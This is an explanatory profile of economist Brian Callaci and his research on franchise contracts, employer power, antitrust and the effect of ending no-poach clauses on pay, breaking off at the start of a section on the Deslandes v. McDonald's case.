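# Brian Callaci: An Economist's Work on Franchising, Monopoly, Labor and AI

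## From union researcher to chief economist

Brian Callaci is an American labor economist who studies how large companies control workers they do not formally employ. He is chief economist of the Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopoly, and wrote *Chains of Command*, a 2026 book on the American franchise industry. He belongs to the antimonopoly movement, whose scholars and campaigners want competition law to limit private economic power as well as keep consumer prices low. His research covers franchising, contract clauses that stop employers from hiring each other's workers, and the technology that companies use to direct and monitor staff. He became interested in franchising while working for labor unions, before he trained as an economist.

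### Career

Callaci earned a bachelor's degree in economics from Franklin & Marshall College in Pennsylvania in 2005. Before graduate school, he worked as a researcher for labor organizations. Data & Society's profile *Brian Callaci* lists UNITE HERE, Workers United and Change to Win among them. The three are closely related. A garment workers' union and a hotel and restaurant workers' union merged to form UNITE HERE, and Workers United later broke away from it. Change to Win, a federation of unions, is now called the Strategic Organizing Center.

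Callaci started out helping to organize industrial laundries. In his 2021 essay *It's Time for Labor to Embrace Antimonopoly*, he recalls that the smallest and largest laundry companies were the hardest to deal with. Tiny, poorly funded shops kept opening and undercutting union wages, while national corporations could withstand any pressure from the union. The union's successes came at small and midsize regional firms, which could not vastly outspend it, and the midsize firms were the best employers.

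Callaci became interested in franchising through the Fight for $15, the movement for a $15 minimum wage that began among fast-food workers in 2012. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Pitchfork Economics, he described himself as a mid-level staffer with a "very minor" role in the campaign. His boss told him to look at franchising, in which one company (the franchisor) owns a brand and sets its rules, and a separate business (the franchisee) pays to run an outlet under it. His mentors had come out of the garment trades, which had a very similar structure to fast food. Big clothing brands subcontract their sewing to small factories that cannot afford to raise wages, so a union has to pressure the brand.

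Callaci then went to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he received a master's degree in 2016 and a doctorate in 2019, both in economics. Its economics department has been a center of heterodox economics since the 1970s, when it hired a group of radical economists that included Samuel Bowles, Herbert Gintis and Richard Edwards. Heterodox economists reject some or all of the standard neoclassical approach, which tends to explain business arrangements as efficient responses to market conditions. Much of the Amherst economists' work was about power in the workplace, including who gives orders and how employers get effort out of workers. Callaci told Pitchfork Economics that he saw franchising as a mechanism of "control without responsibility", while the economics profession saw only efficiency. The title of his early article *What Do Franchisees Do?* (2021) echoes "What Do Bosses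 Do?", a 1974 essay in which the economist Stephen Marglin argued that early factory owners gathered workers under one roof mainly to control them.

After the doctorate, he became a postdoctoral scholar at Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York that studies the social effects of data-driven technology and automation. He held that post in May 2020, when Phenomenal World published his article on automation and worker surveillance. According to Data & Society, he studies how firms use innovations in law and technology to redraw their boundaries, often leaving workers and small businesses outside the company that controls their economic lives.

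The date of his move to Open Markets is less certain. The Open Markets Institute announced his appointment to a newly created post in an undated statement. He held the post by July 2023, when a research paper listed the institute as his affiliation. The University of Utah's conference page *Brian Callaci*, last updated in November 2022, still listed him at Data & Society, but this is weak evidence because such pages can be out of date. The Business History Conference's profile *Brian Callaci*, for example, gives the same old title for a talk from 2026.

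His biographies also leave it unclear whether he returned to union work in between. Open Markets Institute's profile *Brian Callaci* lists the Strategic Organizing Center and Workers United as his previous employers and omits Data & Society. The Strategic Organizing Center is the newer name of Change to Win, so the institute may have used the new name for a job he held before graduate school. But the profile does not date the job, so a second period of union work after 2020 would fit equally well. The staff list on Open Markets Institute's *Our People* does not include him, although he introduced himself as chief economist in the 2026 podcast interview. The list is undated and may be incomplete, so it does not show whether he has left.

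Callaci does much of his research with others. He regularly works on law and policy with Sandeep Vaheesan, the legal director of Open Markets, and they have written about mergers, independent contractors and the legal origins of gig work. Marshall Steinbaum, an economist at the University of Utah who studies employer concentration and wages, and the economist Sérgio Pinto co-wrote some of his franchising papers. Matthew Gibson, an economist at Williams College, and Matt Walsh joined Callaci, Steinbaum and Pinto on a study of no-poach clauses, which forbid one employer from hiring another's workers.

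### Employer power and the Chicago School

Callaci's work depends on a few ideas, the first of which is monopsony. *Labor Concentration Across the Atlantic* (2023) defines it as the ability of employers, acting alone, to pay workers less than the competitive level, and notes that it reduces output as well as wages. In a textbook labor market, employers lack this power because an underpaid worker can easily take another job.

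Output falls because hiring one more worker can mean raising everyone's pay. Suppose a restaurant pays ten cooks $15 an hour and would have to offer $16 to attract an eleventh. If it must pay them all the same, the eleventh cook costs $26 an hour, which is her own $16 plus a $1 raise for each of the other ten. If she would bring in $20 an hour, the restaurant would lose money by hiring her, even though $20 is more than her wage. So it doesn't hire her, and wages stay at $15. With enough rival employers nearby, the restaurant would have to pay the going rate to keep any cooks, and could hire another at that same rate.

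Monopsony in this sense concerns the direct employer, but in much of the economy another firm makes the important decisions. A vertical restraint is a contract term that one firm uses to limit how another firm above or below it in the supply chain does business. McDonald's restricts its franchisees' choice of prices, suppliers and opening hours, and Amazon prescribes routes to the separate companies that run its branded delivery vans. The cooks and drivers do what David Weil, a former head of the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, named "fissured work", which is work that benefits a large company but is done by people whom a contractor, franchisee or platform employs or engages.

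Antitrust law governs whether a company may control other businesses this way, and on this question Callaci and his employer both oppose the Chicago School. This group of lawyers and economists, many of them at the University of Chicago, held that antitrust law should serve consumer welfare, which in practice came to mean low prices and high output. They also defended vertical restraints, such as the limits a manufacturer places on its dealers. They reasoned that a manufacturer gains nothing from making its dealers inefficient, so its restrictions probably help sell the product. The Supreme Court moved toward this view in *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), reasoning that restraints such as sales territories could increase efficiency. The consumer welfare standard has dominated American antitrust policy since the 1980s.

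Callaci and Vaheesan, in *How Antitrust Can Help Tame Capital and Empower Labor*, trace the problem to a change in the rules on vertical restraints. From the 1940s through the 1970s, a corporation had only limited power to control another business by contract. If it wanted tight control of an outlet, it had to own it, which made it the employer, with all the duties that labor law imposes. Once the courts relaxed the rules, a company could have the control and leave the duties to someone else. The efficiency defense does not address this. A restraint may well help sell hamburgers and also mean that thousands of workers are no longer employed by the company that sets their conditions, but a test based only on prices and output captures only the first effect.

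The Open Markets Institute criticizes neoclassical economics more harshly than Callaci, its chief economist, does. Announcing his appointment, Katherine Dill, the institute's director of operations and special projects, blamed a "neoclassical, fact-free, charade" for distorting antitrust economics and presented his hiring as a move to change that. Callaci accepts part of the opposing argument. He told Pitchfork Economics that franchising can align the incentives of a brand and its operators, but he objects that economists stop there.

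### Unions and monopoly

Labor unions have had reasons to be wary of antitrust law. A union exists to stop workers from competing with each other on wages, and in the early decades of antitrust, employers and the government used the law against labor activity, so Congress wrote protections for unions into the Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932. Many trade unionists have also believed that concentrated markets are good for them. A union facing three giant companies has only three contracts to negotiate, and a company with few competitors earns extra profits (economists call them rents) that it can share with its workers.

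In *Labor Unions and the Problem of Monopoly*, published in *Politics & Society*, Callaci (2023) disputes this belief by looking at industries with many small employers. Coal mining, garment making and trucking were so competitive that an employer who raised wages alone risked losing business to one who did not. Unions responded with the master agreement, a contract that set a single wage floor for employers across a region, so those firms had to compete on something other than wages. Many employers came to like the arrangement because antitrust law largely barred them from coordinating with each other, but a union could steady the market for them.

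Skilled craftsmen can often win such terms because employers cannot replace them. In *How Antitrust Law Can Help Rebuild Labor* (2023), his summary of the article on the Marxist Sociology Blog, Callaci points out that these unions organized workers employers could replace, so scarce skills do not explain their success.

Master agreements bound only the employers who signed them, so a new non-union firm could always undercut those employers. The New Deal's National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 fixed this by letting the government extend a union contract to non-union employers. In some industries, the government copied the contract almost whole into a binding code. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935, but trucking kept a looser version because a separate law passed that year regulated the industry and kept its prices stable. The Teamsters union built on those rules, and by 1958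 workers at small trucking firms earned wages in the same range as those of the best-paid factory workers.

These cases show that a union can raise wages without bargaining with a monopolist. It is less clear whether a union can do so alone, since in trucking and under the New Deal codes the government was also limiting price competition. Callaci describes the Teamsters' gains as a transfer from manufacturers to the people who moved their goods, but manufacturers who could raise their prices will have passed some of the cost on to customers. Under the consumer welfare standard, those higher prices count only as a loss, so Callaci's position requires a standard that also gives weight to workers' incomes.

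He had already used the argument to answer a critic from the left. Matt Bruenig, founder of the think tank People's Policy Project, argues that only large companies can afford generous benefits, and that American labor law makes small employers harder to organize because a union must win a majority at each workplace. In the 2021 essay, Callaci answered that a giant company is also a collection of separate workplaces. Amazon can route packages around a warehouse where workers are on strike, which a small firm cannot do. On benefits, he noted that the garment and mining unions and the Teamsters pooled money from many employers to pay for housing, health centers and vacation resorts.

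These replies are stronger than the wage figures he gives for meatpacking. In 1982 the union's base rate there was $10.69 an hour, or $29.14 adjusted for inflation. When he wrote, four companies controlled 80 percent of the market and the industry's average wage was $14.23. But he compares a union rate with an industry-wide average, and the packers were attacking their unions in the same years, so concentration alone may not explain the fall. Research on local labor markets gives him firmer support. According to Equitable Growth's *Employer concentration suppresses wages for several million U.S. workers*, Steinbaum and several other economists found lower average wages in places with higher employer concentration.

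The second article of 2023, which Callaci and Vaheesan wrote for the journal *New Labor Forum*, turns from history to policy. They argue that antitrust is the better tool for much fissured work because it governs how firms treat each other, while labor law governs what an employer does inside its own firm. They want the Federal Trade Commission to restrict vertical restraints again, under its power to prohibit "unfair methods of competition." They also want officials to judge mergers by their effect on workers. A court did something close to this in 2022, when it blocked Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because the merger would have hurt best-selling authors.

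They also criticize the power of large retailers over suppliers. When Walmart pressed clothing makers for lower prices, the clothing makers pressed the yarn maker Carolina Mills, which blamed its decline on this pressure. Callaci and Vaheesan cite an estimate that retailers' growing power as buyers accounts for about 10 percent of the gap that opened between productivity and wages from 1978 to 2014.

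Some of this program has met practical problems. Prager (2025), in *Antitrust Enforcement in Labor Markets*, reports that the agencies have brought substantially more labor cases since 2010 but that basic questions remain open, including how to define a labor market. If officials cannot say which jobs compete for the same workers, they will struggle to show that a merger leaves those workers with too few employers.

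Callaci and Vaheesan do not expect antitrust to be enough on its own. They consider collective bargaining more effective than competition between employers because it is "always an option", while breaking up a large company often is not. This is hard to reconcile with the opening of Callaci's 2021 essay, where he called it nearly impossible to win a union contract from an employer determined to resist. Bargaining can be the dependable remedy only if labor law changes first, and Callaci calls for such changes in his summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog. He wants stronger rules on joint employment, under which two firms can both be responsible for the same worker. He would also repeal the 1947 ban on secondary boycotts, which stops workers at a supplier or franchisee from taking action against the corporation behind it. And he favors public wage boards for whole industries, such as the one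 California legislators proposed for fast food in 2021. Such a board could bind every employer in the industry, including the non-union firms that the old master agreements never covered.

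## How franchisors control businesses they do not own

A local franchisee usually pays the staff of a McDonald's restaurant and is their legal employer. Under a typical franchise contract, the franchisee pays a royalty of 4 to 11 percent of gross sales and agrees to run the outlet as the franchisor prescribes. In *What Do Franchisees Do?*, Callaci argues that such contracts let a franchisor hold down wages without setting them, because the franchisor controls so many other decisions that labor becomes one of the few costs the franchisee can still cut.

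### Why the owner cuts labor

Economists usually explain franchising as a way to motivate managers. A salaried manager at Burger King has little reason to put in effort that headquarters can't observe, while a franchisee keeps the outlet's profit after royalties. Callaci adds that franchisees mostly manage other people, who earn a wage but no share of the profit. A stronger incentive for the owner can therefore mean more pressure on the staff.

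Franchisors and franchisees also have different interests in prices. The franchisor takes a share of sales, so it can gain from a discount that loses the franchisee money. Suppose an outlet sells $1,000,000 of food a year. It pays a $50,000 royalty, $300,000 for supplies, $270,000 for rent and other overheads, and $300,000 in wages, which leaves the owner $80,000. The franchisor then orders a promotion that cuts prices by 12.5%, and customers buy 20% more food. Sales rise to $1,050,000 and the royalty to $52,500. But supplies now cost $360,000, so the owner's income falls to $67,500, even if the outlet needs no extra staff time to serve the additional customers.

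A franchisee whose contract covers prices, suppliers and hours can't end the promotion, look for a cheaper supplier or close during slow hours, as an independent owner could. To get back to $80,000 she has to cut the wage bill by $12,500, about 4 percent, while running a busier restaurant. One McDonald's franchisee told the Washington Post in 2014 that when she complained about price caps, the company told her to "just pay your employees less."

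Other contract terms make it harder for a franchisee to leave. In Callaci's model, a franchisee works harder the more the franchise is worth compared with her next-best option, and the franchisor can make that option worse. The average contract bars her from competing with the chain for 19 months after she leaves. In 93 percent of contracts she pledges her personal assets, and 91 percent let the franchisor choose where any lawsuit takes place. Bhupinder Baber, who ran two Quiznos shops in California, spent $100,000 and 18 months fighting his venue clause before any court heard the merits of his case, according to Facundo's (2026) review of Callaci's book in *The American Prospect*.

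Callaci compares the arrangement to what the economists Skott and Guy call power-biased technology, which shifts income toward employers by improving their control of workers, even if it doesn't make production more efficient. Their example is GPS in long-haul trucks. A company that can see where its drivers are doesn't need to pay them as much to keep them working hard. In a franchise, the franchisee watches the workers, and Callaci writes that the contracts turn franchisees into "human surveillance cameras."

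### Evidence from 530 contracts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires franchisors to give prospective franchisees a disclosure document that includes the standard contract. Wisconsin also requires franchisors to file the document with the state. Callaci collected all 1,029 documents from one year's filings and built a sample of 530, leaving out chains with fewer than 80 outlets. He dates the filings to 2017, though a later paper on the same contracts gives the year as 2016. The sample covers established chains, so it provides little evidence about small or failing ones.

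The table gives Callaci's figures for fast food, for hotels and for the whole sample.

| Contract term | Fast food (78 chains) | Hotels and motels (39 chains) | All industries (530 chains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franchisor sets opening hours | 92% | 46% | 64% |
| Franchisor may set maximum or minimum prices | 56% | 74% | 44% |
| Average share of supplies from restricted sources | 78% | 24% | 47% |
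| Franchisor must approve products | 95% | 69% | 91% |
| Franchisor has independent access to franchisee's data | 83% | 74% | 79% |
| Franchisor has right of first refusal if franchisee sells | 92% | 18% | 85% |
| Average non-compete period after leaving | 20 months | None | 19 months |

The outlet in the example is therefore realistic, but its franchisor is stricter than many. Nearly half of the fast-food chains claim no right to set prices, so their franchisees could try to charge more when costs rise. Control over hours and suppliers is much more common than control over prices.

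*Puppet Entrepreneurship* (Callaci 2021) uses the same contracts to study electronic monitoring. Franchisors often monitor outlets through the cash register, which lets them see sales as they happen. Callaci found that they most often use remote monitoring with inexperienced franchisees and with those they already restrict tightly. He distinguishes entrepreneurial franchises, where the owner knows the business and makes real decisions, from effort-intensive ones, where the owner carries out prescribed tasks while the franchisor watches closely.

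The split matters because one standard theory holds that companies franchise to use owners' local knowledge. A franchisor that wanted owners' judgment would presumably let them make decisions, but many of these contracts leave them few to make. Callaci suggests that regulators could use the distinction to decide when a supposedly independent business is really an employee, in the gig economy as well as in franchising. The monitoring pattern has more innocent explanations, though. A newcomer may need closer supervision, and a franchisor with many rules, whatever their purpose, has more to check.

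If restraints push owners to cut labor costs, pay should be lower where franchisors impose more of them. Callaci, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Vertical Restraints and Labor Markets in Franchised Industries*, tested this by using employer names to match the 530 contracts to 8.7 million online job ads from 2007 and from 2010 to 2021. Almost half of the ads came from restaurant chains. Average pay was below $50,000 in each of the ten most common occupations.

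Callaci and his colleagues then compared posted salaries for the same occupation in the same area and quarter. Chains that fixed opening hours, controlled prices, chose the products or had access to franchisees' data tended to advertise lower pay. But when the researchers also held industry constant, very few of the differences remained statistically significant. Chains in the same industry tend to write similar contracts, which leaves little variation to compare. Fast food may pay badly because of its contract restraints or for reasons unrelated to franchising, and these data can't separate the two. The pay data are also limited, since only about 15 percent of ads stated a salary until early 2018 and about 30 percent after that. The researchers call the results correlations and leave the causal question to other work.

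Two older studies that they cite compare franchised restaurants with restaurants the brand owns. Alan Krueger found in 1991 that the franchised ones paid less, and MinWoong Ji and David Weil found in 2015 that franchised restaurants broke wage and hour laws more often. These comparisons are closer to what Callaci needs because they stay within one industry, but the differences could simply be due to ownership. A franchisee keeps the money she saves on wages, while a salaried manager does not. An independent diner's owner has the same incentive as a franchisee, so the missing comparison is between franchised outlets and similar independent businesses.

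Contracts are also limited as evidence of control because they establish a franchisor's rights but not how often it uses them. A company may hold the power to set prices for years without using it. It may also control more than the contract mentions, because 73 percent of contracts let the franchisor rewrite the operations manual on its own. The McDonald's manual, for example, sets a maximum of sixty seconds for an order.

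Internal documents are better evidence of what franchisors actually do. *Franchisor Power as Employment Control* (Elmore and Griffith, 2021) and an earlier article by Griffith combine 44 contracts with documents from two large joint-employment cases. Elmore and Griffith argue that some franchisors may legally be joint employers of the franchisee's workers. Two cases can show that franchisors sometimes have this much influence, but not how often.

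### How franchisors won these rights

Large American companies in the late nineteenth century mostly grew by owning their operations and employing their workers directly. *Control Without Responsibility* (Callaci 2021) describes how franchise chains in the mid-twentieth century grew instead by controlling separate firms through contracts. Antitrust law was initially an obstacle, and Callaci's book *Chains of Command*, published in April 2026, attributes the law's later change to decades of lobbying and litigation by franchisors.

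According to Facundo's account of the book, the campaign began in 1959, when William Rosenberg of Dunkin' Donuts and other franchisors formed the International Franchise Association (IFA). In 1962 Robert Bork, then a young lawyer and later a leading figure of the Chicago School, spoke on vertical restraints at the association's first legal symposium. Fifteen years later the Supreme Court decided *Sylvania*, which ended the presumption that such restraints were illegal. Callaci writes that it is "less clear" how far the Chicago School and the association coordinated their legal strategy. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the opinion, listed "Posner, Baxter, Bork" in his notes before the justices met. The list is good evidence that the school's ideas reached the Court, but weaker evidence that the school and the association planned the campaign together.

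In *Principe v. McDonald's*, a federal court then extended the franchisors' victory. McDonald's required franchisees to lease their premises from the company as well as license its brand. Antitrust law limits a seller's power to make customers take one product to get another, but the court treated the license and the lease as a single product.

Price restrictions took longer, with the Supreme Court dropping its automatic ban on minimum resale prices only in 2007, in *Leegin*. Callaci and colleagues consider price-setting legal in practically all cases since then, at least under federal law, because defendants almost always win under the case-by-case test that replaced the ban. Franchise lawyers have been more cautious. *Ensuring System-Wide Compliance with Price Promotions*, a legal paper on the IFA's website, warns that there is no simple yes or no answer to whether a franchisor may now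 dictate prices.

In the 1970s, franchisees sought federal and state laws against the terms they disliked. Facundo reports that they and their lawyers could not agree on whether franchisees were small-business owners or workers, which kept them from forming a proper opposition. The FTC settled for a rule that makes franchisors tell buyers what they are agreeing to but does not restrict the terms themselves. Iowa went further in 1992, with a law that required good cause to terminate a franchise and gave franchisees more freedom to choose suppliers. The IFA, which in 2002 called it "the worst law in the country," spent years trying to get it repealed.

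Employment law, which developed separately, determined who would be liable to the workers. In a 1968 case about the Southland Corporation, the franchisor of 7-Eleven, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Southland was not a joint employer because it did not control the franchisee's labor relations. The board has since changed its test several times. In 2002 it looked for "direct and immediate" control over employment, and in 2015 it began to count indirect and unused control as well. The board under Donald Trump reversed this, and the board under Joe Biden wrote another broad rule, which a federal court blocked.

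Callaci objects that even the broad tests are based on control over workers. In the earlier example, the franchisor orders a promotion and never mentions wages. Under the 2002 test, it is clearly not an employer. The 2015 test might not count it as one either, since the franchisor only narrowed the owner's choices until cutting labor costs was the obvious one left.

### The industry's reply

Michael Seid, managing director of the franchise consultancy MSA Worldwide, has written a long rebuttal. He has a stake in the dispute because his firm advises on building franchise systems and he used to sit on the IFA's board. He wrote the rebuttal before reading *Chains of Command*, so he was responding to Callaci's earlier work and to what he expected the book to say.

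Seid's best argument, in *The Ghost of David Weil and the Machinery of Anti-Franchise Advocacy*, concerns trademark law. He points out that the Lanham Act of 1946 requires a company that licenses its trademark to control quality, and that the company can lose the trademark if it doesn't. Quality control also benefits franchisees, because one dirty restaurant can damage the name they all use. On Seid's account, approved suppliers and recipes protect a franchisee's investment, and she still decides whom to hire and how to run the restaurant from day to day.

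This is a convincing defense of rules about food and cleanliness, but it doesn't cover the whole contract. Hotel chains also have trademarks to protect, yet those in Callaci's sample impose no non-compete period and restrict only about a quarter of supplies. More than half of all the chains have no right to set prices. Trademark law therefore can't require non-competes, broad supply restrictions or a right to set prices, though such terms may help a business in other ways.

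Seid also argues that franchisees are real owners who build equity they can sell or leave to their children. He has seen first-generation Americans build companies with a hundred outlets. He thinks the fair comparison is with starting an independent business, where nobody supplies the brand, training or supply chain.

The contracts limit this ownership but do not disprove it. Nearly all require the franchisor's approval before a franchisee can transfer the business, and 85 percent give the franchisor the right of first refusal, which can lower the sale price. Facundo notes that by 2003 single-store owners made up 80 percent of franchisees but had less than half of the outlets, and that multi-store owners had the leverage to negotiate better terms. Callaci's description of franchisees as powerless fits small operators best, and his own category of entrepreneurial franchises allows for franchisees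 who do not fit it.

The 530 contracts can't settle Seid's comparison with independent businesses, because they contain no evidence on what the same people would have earned alone. One study that Callaci cites calculated that McDonald's leaves its franchisees more profit than it has to. For Seid's side, this is a sign of mutual benefit. In Callaci's model, the extra profit makes the threat of termination effective, because the franchisee has more to lose. Both interpretations can be true, and neither covers the workers' share.

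Seid is less convincing when he dismisses Callaci's output as advocacy without peer review. The Open Markets Institute is an advocacy group, but *What Do Franchisees Do?* and the job-advertisement study were both peer-reviewed elsewhere. His complaint that Callaci forgets the consumer is only partly fair. Callaci and colleagues present the argument that price caps stop a franchisee with little local competition from overcharging, and they concede that restraints might benefit consumers at workers' expense. Seid also argues that no-poach clauses can't trap fast-food workers because they change jobs so often, a claim that research on pay can test directly.

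### Remedies and the fight over joint employment

In *Antitrust Remedies for Fissured Work*, a 2023 *Cornell Law Review* article, Vaheesan and Callaci defend their call for the FTC to restrict vertical restraints. They argue that the efficiency case for these restraints rests on questionable assumptions and leaves out less restrictive ways to achieve the same ends. Ace Hardware is an example of another way to organize a chain, with semi-independent stores that coordinate through a cooperative. For some kinds of fissured work, they think employment law or franchise law would be the better tool.

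A franchisor that lost these powers would again have to choose between controlling its outlets less and owning them. Seid expects broader joint-employment rules to have a similar effect. He says they would push brands toward company-owned outlets and eliminate opportunities for people to own a business. The two sides mostly agree on what would happen but disagree about whether it would be bad. Callaci sees a clear advantage in direct employment, because workers could bargain with the company that makes the decisions. He and his co-authors point to Starbucks, which does not use the franchise model and where a union drive has spread from store to store. But people who hoped to own a franchise would have fewer chances to do so, and the proposal has no obvious way to compensate them.

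The evidence for such a rule is also incomplete. When the FTC signaled interest in regulating exclusive contracts in 2021, Commissioner Christine Wilson dissented, and critics argued that nobody had documented the harm. Callaci and colleagues reply that the courts had no empirical proof of the benefits when they relaxed the law. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't prove harm, and the wage results from Callaci and colleagues can't prove it either.

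Facundo, whose review is otherwise sympathetic, doubts Callaci's hope that franchisees will challenge the franchisors. Iowa already had its law when Baber was fighting Quiznos, but it didn't help him because his shop was in California and his contract sent the dispute to Colorado. Franchisees have also tended to side with the brands against unions. In California in 2023, the IFA and the Service Employees International Union agreed on a higher minimum wage for fast food, which became $20 an hour, and a council to oversee pay and conditions. In return, the union stopped lobbying for a state joint-employment rule, so liability did not change. Franchisees would pay the higher wage, and one of their leaders complained that they had no true representation in the talks.

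Congress may now settle the joint-employment question in the franchisors' favor. On December 2, 2026, the House passed the American Franchise Act by 231 votes to 187, with 20 Democrats in support. Under the bill, a franchisor would be a joint employer only if it directly controlled wages, hiring and discipline (Henderson, *American Franchise Act Passes House*, 2026). The White House had signaled its support in September (International Franchise Association, *Trump Administration Signals Support for American Franchise Act*, 2026), and the bill now awaits action in the Senate. A statute would be much harder to reverse than a labor board ruling, so a new president could no longer broaden the test by appointing new board members. But the bill concerns liability for workers, while the restraints themselves fall under antitrust law, so a future FTC could still try the remedy that Vaheesan and Callaci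 propose.

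## Did ending no-poach clauses raise pay?

Between 2018 and 2020, the attorney general of Washington State got 239 franchise chains to give up their no-poach clauses, each on a known date. This allowed Callaci and four other economists to better test whether franchise restraints lower pay, which his 530 contracts could not settle. In *The Effect of Franchise No-poaching Restrictions on Worker Earnings*, Callaci, Gibson and colleagues (2024) estimate that ending the clauses raised the chains' advertised pay by about 6 percent. The evidence is stronger for managers than for cooks and cashiers.

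### The Washington campaign

A franchise no-poach clause bars a franchisee from hiring people who work for another franchisee of the same chain. A cook at one McDonald's could leave for Burger King, but not for a McDonald's with a different owner. Most workers had probably never heard of the clause, because it was in a contract between the franchisee and the franchisor.

The economists Alan Krueger and Orley Ashenfelter drew attention to these clauses in 2017, when they found them in 58 percent of contracts at 156 large chains. They suggested two ways the clauses could lower pay. Workers with fewer places to go have less leverage when asking for a raise, and employers who pay badly lose fewer workers, so low pay costs them less.

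After the New York Times covered their paper, Washington's attorney general began investigating. Seven fast-food chains, including McDonald's, signed agreements in July 2018. Tax preparers, gyms and car-rental companies followed, and the last chains signed in February 2020. Each chain promised to stop enforcing its no-poach clause anywhere in the country, to leave it out of future contracts and to tell its franchisees. The chains admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages, and nobody had to inform the workers. Only Jersey Mike's, a sandwich chain, asked a court to dismiss the state's lawsuit. It settled soon after the judge refused.

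### Comparing chains that signed at different times

Pay was rising across the economy in these years, so a before-and-after comparison would credit the campaign with raises that would have come anyway. A difference-in-differences design takes the change in pay at employers that signed and subtracts the change at employers that didn't. The design is "staggered" when the policy reaches employers at different times. In this invented example, Chain A signs at the start of year 2 and Chain B at the start of year 3.

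| Hourly pay | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | $10.00 | $10.90 | $11.60 |
| Chain B | $11.00 | $11.40 | $12.30 |
| Employer C (never signs) | $12.00 | $12.40 | $12.80 |

Employer C raises pay by 40 cents a year. If Chain A had done the same, it would have paid $10.40 in year 2 and $10.80 in year 3, so signing added 50 cents and then 80 cents. Chain B would have paid $11.80 in year 3, so signing added 50 cents. The average of the three effects is 60 cents.

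Callaci and colleagues predict what pay would otherwise have been using only employers that had not signed, or had not yet signed, an agreement. Chain A would therefore be the wrong comparison for Chain B, because A's pay was still rising as a result of its own agreement. Between years 2 and 3, B's pay rises by 90 cents and A's by 70 cents, so comparing them would suggest an effect of only 20 cents. The researchers measure pay changes in percentages and time in calendar quarters. They also adjust for each employer's usual pay in an occupation, national changes in that occupation's pay, and local changes in pay generally.

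The main assumption is that, without the agreements, pay at the chains would have moved in parallel with pay at the comparison employers. Nobody can observe that directly, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' pay trends before the chains signed.

The method also assumes that the agreements did not affect pay at the comparison employers, which is doubtful for close rivals, since a restaurant may have to raise wages when the McDonald's next door does. To check, the researchers treated franchise chains outside the campaign as if they had signed in the summer of 2018. In the Glassdoor data, pay at those chains also rose a little. The researchers therefore prefer to use comparison employers from different industries, such as online retailers and security firms.

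The study uses two sources of pay data, both running to the end of 2021. One is online job advertisements collected by Burning Glass Technologies, starting in 2017. The other is pay that workers reported to the website Glassdoor, starting in 2008.

### What happened to pay

The table gives the average change in pay after a chain signed. Every row except the second uses employers in other industries as the comparison group.

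| Estimate | Job advertisements | Glassdoor reports |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| All jobs, compared with employers in the same industries | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| All jobs, before the pandemic only | 7.6% | −1.0% |
| Hourly jobs | 4.5% | 0.9% (not significant) |
| Salaried jobs | 5.3% | 7.0% |

The hourly and salaried estimates come from separate calculations, so they do not average out to the figure for all jobs.

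Advertised pay rose almost at once. Glassdoor pay took nearly two years to show a clear gain, then settled about 4 percent above the level the researchers would otherwise have expected. The "4 percent" in the paper's summary refers to that later level, while the 6 percent is an average over the whole period after signing.

The job-ad estimate is slightly smaller than in the July 2023 draft, where Callaci, Gibson and colleagues (2023) reported a rise in advertised pay of 6.6 percent in the summary but 6.1 percent in the introduction. The Glassdoor average fell from 2.4 to 2.3 percent, and the summary figure of about 4 percent did not change.

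The median advertised salary at these chains was about $28,000 in 2015 dollars. At that salary, a 6 percent raise would be $1,680 a year, a 4 percent raise $1,120 and a 2.3 percent raise $644. These figures assume full-time work, and a cook working half the hours would gain half as much.

### How well the result holds up

Advertised pay can differ from what workers receive, because employers can exaggerate and new hires can bargain, but earlier research found that Burning Glass wages closely match government data on what new hires earn. Francine Lafontaine, Saattvic and Margaret Slade, who have also studied these clauses, pointed out that some salaries in the Burning Glass data may be estimates based on similar jobs rather than figures from the employer. Callaci and colleagues then dropped every ad that came from LinkedIn or Indeed, where such estimates were most likely, and found a slightly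 larger effect.

Glassdoor avoids this problem because workers report what they are paid, but its results are harder to interpret. Even for the chains that signed first, the clear gains began only in the spring of 2020, during the pandemic. Before the pandemic, Glassdoor pay at the chains had fallen by about 1 percent relative to the comparison group. The researchers explain that many workers report wages their employers set some time earlier, so changes in pay show up late in the data. That delay would explain the lack of an early gain, but not a fall. The job ads are more convincing because they show a large rise before the pandemic as well.

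Minimum wage increases in many states during the period and restaurants' struggle to find staff in 2021 could also have raised pay at these chains. Both would raise pay most for the lowest-paid workers, and the chains in the study advertised average pay of about $33,000, against $49,000 at employers in the other industries. The controls for occupation and place may not remove all of that difference. But the estimates are nearly as large when the chains are compared with employers in the same industries, which faced many of the same pressures. A higher minimum wage should also help hourly workers more than managers, but in both datasets salaried staff gained more.

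The researchers suggest that franchisees began recruiting each other's managers once they knew the clause was gone, and that hourly workers found out more slowly, by seeing colleagues move. This is plausible, but Glassdoor data show no reliable pay gain for hourly workers, who make up 77 percent of the site's reports from these chains. That result is compatible with Seid's claim that no-poach clauses can't trap fast-food workers, though the 4.5 percent rise in advertised hourly pay counts against it.

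Lafontaine and her co-authors provide some independent support. They studied only restaurants, with data that end in 2019, and found sizeable pay gains at chains that had used the clauses. They assume all these chains had stopped enforcing the clauses by then, whether or not they had signed with Washington. Callaci and his colleagues see no evidence for that assumption. Both teams find that pay rose, but they disagree about why.

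Defenders of no-poach clauses argue that they protect investment in training. A franchisee who trains someone to run a McDonald's kitchen may lose her to another McDonald's that didn't pay for the training. This argument fits no-poach clauses well because much of what she learns is useful only within the chain. But that also means other franchisees in the chain would pay the most for her skills. If the clauses had raised pay by encouraging training, pay should have fallen after they ended, but it had not fallen by the end of 2021. The study measured only pay, and franchisees may still have cut back on training or charged customers more.

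### The McDonald's case

In June 2017, Leinani Deslandes, a McDonald's worker, sued the company over its no-poach clause. The legal dispute in *Deslandes v. McDonald's* was over whether the clause was a deal between competing employers not to hire each other's staff or an ordinary part of running a franchise. A deal between competitors could be illegal automatically. If the clause was an ordinary part of running a franchise, Deslandes would have to prove that McDonald's had power over wages in her local labor market.

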